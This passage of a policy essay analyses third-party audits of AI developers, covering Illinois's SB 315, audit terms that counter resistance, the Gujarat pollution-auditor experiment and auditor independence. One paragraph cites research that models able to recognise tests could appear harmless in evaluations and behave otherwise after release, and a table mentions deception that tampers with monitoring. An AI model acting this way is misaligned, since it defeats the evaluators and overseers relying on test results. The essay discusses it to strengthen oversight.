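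The low cost of the audit explains why the companies didn't fight the law, but not why they campaigned for it. OpenAI said it wanted uniform rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes OpenAI's argument for "reverse federalism", in which nearly identical state laws add up to a national standard. A developer has good reason to prefer three similar laws to three different ones. SB 315 also lets a company comply by following a federal rule instead, if the state decides it is at least as demanding.

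However, a desire for uniformity doesn't explain support for the audit clause, because the audit is the main difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. A developer that cared only about uniformity would have asked Illinois to copy California and leave the audit out. OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted the audit to get a law that otherwise suited them, or they may have wanted it.

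Companies that wanted the law may have done so because it would burden their rivals more. This is unlikely to apply to small competitors, which the revenue threshold exempts. Among large developers, a company that already works with outside evaluators will find an audit easier than one that doesn't. It can also stop worrying that a less careful competitor will save money and time by avoiding scrutiny. Supporting the law for these reasons is selfish, but the effect is much the same as supporting it out of conviction, because the law makes every large developer do what the more open ones already do.

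Protection from lawsuits is a weaker explanation. SB 315 contains no safe harbour for companies that pass their audits, and it doesn't change their duties under other laws. An amendment states that people can't sue under the act itself. A clean report might still help a developer persuade a court that it had been careful, but a report that listed deviations would help the plaintiff. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in September of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so both companies have reason to consider how a published audit might affect a lawsuit.

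The changes Anthropic sought are better evidence of its attitude to the audits than its public statements, but the evidence is mixed. According to Schweikert, later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI Project, a non-profit that campaigned for the audits. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. A company that wanted the audits to work would ask for the first two, whereas any company would ask for the third. Schweikert doesn't specify which changes Anthropic requested.

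The record roughly fits the expectation that developers accept compulsory audits more readily when auditors check the company's own commitments, but it isn't a strong test. The trade groups opposed even this modest kind of audit, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has faced a law that gives anyone real power to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The two companies can revoke their offers to embed evaluators, but the offers still count somewhat against the cynical reading, because embedded evaluators may discover things that no Illinois auditor would look for.

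Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to external auditors under the accord, which let them choose the auditor, set the standards and keep the results within the company. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". A trade group can oppose a binding version without any member publicly opposing it. NetChoice's testimony, for instance, carries a note that its views are not necessarily those of its members, so outsiders cannot tell which companies wanted the audit clause removed.

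### Companies that only use AI

All of these proposals target developers. Under them, a hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes would not have to let anyone test it, and neither would a bank that uses one to screen loan applications.

The hospital would learn very little from the published report of the developer's audit. The Illinois auditor looks at plans for preventing disasters that hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property. A model that occasionally leaves a drug allergy out of a summary could harm patients one at a time for years without coming near either threshold. The auditor would have no reason to look for the fault, and the developer could truthfully tell the hospital that it had passed an independent safety audit.

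If Congress passed the federal draft, it would override only state laws about developing models, so states could still require hospitals and banks to test the AI they use. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, while lawsuits are becoming a larger risk for businesses. For an organisation that has no legal duty to audit the AI it uses, the threat of a lawsuit may be the main legal reason to look for faults. The same threat is also a reason to avoid creating written evidence of those faults, as breach lawyers advise their clients to do.

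## Which audit terms would make resistance harder or less worthwhile?

No single audit term counters every form of resistance. A hospital that avoids testing because it fears lawsuits may need some legal protection for its findings, while a developer that would hire the most lenient auditor should not be allowed to choose its own. The table matches each form of resistance with a term that could counter it, and gives one way an organisation could get round each term.

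| Form of resistance | Term that counters it | What the organisation could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the test | A legal right of access, with a penalty for refusal | Argue that the law doesn't apply to it |
| Hiring a lenient auditor | An auditor whom the organisation neither picks nor pays | Lobby whoever does the picking |
| Threatening the tester or ending her access | A ban on retaliation, including over future work | Answer her questions slowly |
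| Narrowing the scope | The auditor sets the scope and lists what she left out | Hide systems she doesn't know about |
| Delaying | A fixed date, or visits at short notice | Claim an emergency |
| Controlling publication | A right to publish, with an outside referee for redactions | Call too many things secret |
| Keeping findings out of writing | Limits on how courts may use findings | Stop at spoken advice out of habit |
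| Filing the report and doing nothing | A deadline to respond, and a repeat test after the repair | Make a repair that works only in the test |

Europe already has a weak version of guaranteed access. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta had not signed.

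They also suggest that an auditor should assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors' standards allow. Grossman's apple buyers reasoned the same way. Assuming the worst should work better for an auditor than for a bank's customers, because the auditor often knows that the missing document exists.

### Penalties, protection and weak tests

In the earlier model, cutting the cost of knowing from $2m to $0.5m turned the organisation's average loss of $0.25m from testing into a gain of $0.2m. Limits on the use of findings in court, and supervisors who went easier on firms that found their own flaws, might achieve this without silencing anyone. An expected penalty of more than $0.25m for not testing would also make the organisation prefer a thorough test.

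But the organisation can also buy an empty test, one that finds nothing. If the expected penalty for refusing is $0.3m, a thorough test costs $0.25m and an empty one costs only the $0.1m fee, then the penalty leads the organisation to buy the empty test.

Lowering the cost of knowing works better, because the organisation then gains $1m from each flaw it finds and repairs. It can still prefer a weaker test if a thorough one costs more. Suppose a thorough test costs $0.4m, and one that is half as likely to find the flaw costs $0.1m. The organisation would lose $0.1m on the thorough test and gain $0.05m on the weaker one, so it would choose the weaker one, even though the thorough test is worth about $0.8m more to society. If the repair cost $3m, the organisation would still rather not find the flaw.

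Repeating some of the tests deals with weak ones more directly. Suppose a second team repeats one test in five and finds any flaw that the first team missed. An organisation that bought an empty test then has a 6% chance of exposure (a 20% chance of a repeat times a 30% chance of a flaw). Even with the cost of knowing back at $2m, a fine of more than $2m for a missed flaw would make the thorough test cheaper. But honest testers also miss flaws, so fining every miss would be unfair. Judging an auditor on many results at once, as an experiment in India did, would be fairer.

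### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that audit terms change behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with a high potential to pollute to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because a plant could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

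Plants shopped around for auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The low price suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four terms:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
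2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

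Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. Under the old terms, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this share to roughly 5%.

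Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new terms. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new terms also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

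Duflo and colleagues introduced the new terms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the terms depended on one another. A plant could have bribed its assigned auditor if nobody had repeated the readings, and if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won an auditor business.

Some false reporting continued under the new terms, since 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. About 30% of plants filed no report, much the same as under the old terms, even though the penalty on paper was closure. Some of these plants had shut down or said that the rule didn't cover them. Making auditors independent therefore didn't reduce outright refusal, which needs a separate term.

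### Would the same terms work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI differs from factory pollution in at least three ways that matter.

The first term is a measurement that a second team can repeat. Chimney smoke has a numerical legal limit, and another team can repeat the reading with the same equipment. There is no agreed equivalent for dangerous AI. If one team gets a model to help with a cyberattack and another fails, the second team may be worse at prompting. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* points out that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, quickly become too easy. It suggests that an outside auditor run each test twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard set, and publish both numbers.

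An AI model is easier to retest than smoke, which disperses, because a developer can save a version of the model for a second team to test next month. The second team would have to confirm that customers are using the same version. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could do this by comparing statistical signatures of the saved version and the one customers use.

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which is a harder problem. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in an evaluation and act otherwise after release. Two honest teams could then get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could also comply just for the day. An unannounced visit could expose them, but not a model that can recognise a test whenever it comes. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators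 need deeper access to the model.

The second difference is the number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Apollo employed about 15 to 20 of them, and has since promised six to OpenAI. With so few organisations, a random draw might assign specialists in deception to an audit of biological weapons risks. A public body could draw at random within each speciality, or choose the auditor itself. The most important feature of the Gujarat scheme was probably that a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor to get a better report, and that requires only that someone other than the audited organisation choose the auditor.

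Finally, Gujarat's regulator acted on what it learned. The Belfer Center's survey shows that policymakers rarely take binding action on findings about frontier models. Making audit reports more honest will change developers' behaviour less if nobody punishes the worst results.

The experiment is therefore most relevant to audits of whether a company kept its promises, such as those in Illinois. A second auditor can read the same logs as the first to check whether a developer ran four weeks of tests. The experiment is less relevant to audits of whether safeguards are good enough, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree.

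### What the main proposals would add

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far to trust an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | Rough cost | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
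| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1m or more | Problems she didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | All models and all relevant records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

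They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth impossible with existing technology.

The labels would make it harder for a company to present a three-week check of one product as an audit of the whole company. Even an accurate check could mislead, because the company may have riskier models that it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse when the facts behind it change, for example if the company replaces the filter that screens users' requests.

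Oddly, though, the auditor's pay has to come from someone other than the audited company only at the third level. Gujarat's audits were simple, taking about a day per visit, but they were still badly wrong when the plant paid the auditor. Independent payment may matter even more at the first level, where the auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more concerned with whether an audit addresses the right question. CDT (2025) recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also warns against making an audit so specific that it crowds out broader inquiry. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. It is one of the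 few audit laws aimed at deployers, and it suggests that employers don't need to resist an audit that requires very little of them.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of the developers' September pledges useful. It rightly distinguishes access from evidence. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop has access, but she has evidence only if she knows which records she hasn't seen and can check what staff tell her. The higher assurance levels are meant to provide such evidence by having auditors account for all of a company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computing power.

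Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related complaint that the White House accord doesn't define who may be an auditor or what independence means. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. At the least, every report should list what the auditor left out and why.

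These proposals deal more with what an auditor can find than with what the company must do next. Since companies gave no specific public response to most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's survey, a deadline for responding may be the most useful addition. For example, a developer might have 30 days to accept or dispute each serious finding in writing and set a date for the fix. The auditor would then repeat the test and publish the result. Because some jailbreaks can't be fixed completely, the law should require companies to answer every finding, but not to fix every one.

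An audit also needs someone to settle disputed findings, because otherwise a company could delay a report by continuing to object. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, put its objections on the record, and send any remaining disagreement to arbitration.

### Would liability shields protect bad audits?

Some proposals offer companies legal protection in return for an audit. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which promotes this approach, describes a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private bodies check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in receive a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

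A law that excuses any audited organisation from compensating its customers could do a lot of damage, because it could make an empty audit more profitable than a thorough one. Suppose the organisation in the model must otherwise compensate its customers in full for their losses. Without the exemption, it gains $1.55m from a thorough audit and nothing from an empty one. With the exemption, an empty audit costs $0.1m and saves the organisation $1.8m in compensation on average, a gain of $1.7m. A thorough audit still gains it $1.55m, so the organisation prefers the empty one, and its customers bear the $1.8m.

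Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented.

A narrower protection could cover only the findings. A court might exclude a finding if the company repaired the flaw by the deadline, but admit it if the company missed the deadline. Companies that repair flaws would then face less legal risk from learning about them, and customers could still sue with other evidence. This would also partly address the concern of Schwarcz and colleagues that secrecy lets a company ignore a warning.

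Auditors also want protection, and for a better reason. An auditor who earns $300,000 from a job could be sued over a disaster that cost billions, or by a developer whose share price fell after an honest report. She might sensibly turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues support a limited safe harbour for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

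Legal protection from developers' lawsuits would shield bad auditors too if it covered everything. There is a strong reason to stop a developer from suing over an honest finding, but hardly any reason to protect an auditor who never did the work. The threat of losing a licence isn't enough by itself to keep auditors honest. Auditors in Gujarat already faced that threat, and nearly a third of their readings were false until someone started repeating the readings to check them.

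### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

Developers reasonably fear that auditors will leak their methods, or that a published report will teach someone how to make a weapon. Companies planning to merge similarly need to examine each other's secrets before the deal is certain. They often use "clean teams", people who may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting clean teams for AI audits. They also suggest having auditors use monitored laptops, having them work on company premises, and splitting an audit so that no single auditor sees everything.

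*Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation works only if both the developer and the evaluator have privacy. A developer that sees an evaluator's private test questions could train its model to answer them, and the next result would mean very little. One technical solution is to run the test on a secured chip that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials used only small models that weren't in public use.

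A right to publish doesn't have to cover instructions for an attack. An auditor can say that she found a serious flaw in the biology safeguards on 3 March and that it could still be exploited on 3 June, without describing it. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report, and the auditor would confirm that the public summary was fair. This would be harder for findings about research speed, because METR's most informative evidence was also what Anthropic's competitors would most like to read. A referee could at least decide whether each redaction was necessary.

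### Will a small group of auditors stay independent?

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that auditors will be biased if developers choose them, even with rules on conflicts of interest. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, because its rules on auditor rotation and recertification failed while plants chose their auditors.

Strict independence rules are also hard to apply in such a small field. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone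 else's direction. They would also train university researchers, which could quickly add many people to the field.

If developers paid for audits through a central fund, auditors would no longer be paid directly by the developers they report on. According to Fathom, Anthropic's own policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The cost would be small. Auditing six developers once a year at $1m each, and repeating one in five audits at the same price, would cost $7.2m a year, or $1.2m per developer.

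Charity is a less reliable source of funding. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' independence standard, lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could refuse all money from developers and still depend on a donor who would lose a lot of money if it published a damaging report. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle both accreditation and funding.

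Companies would then have reason to capture the body that chooses the auditors. Even the NRC, a public regulator with legal powers, let the nuclear industry supply the attackers for its exercises. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments a say in who sits on the board of an oversight body, and drawing many of its members from outside both AI and auditing. Publishing the results of repeat tests for each auditor would also help, because outsiders could see whether the body kept choosing auditors who repeatedly missed problems.
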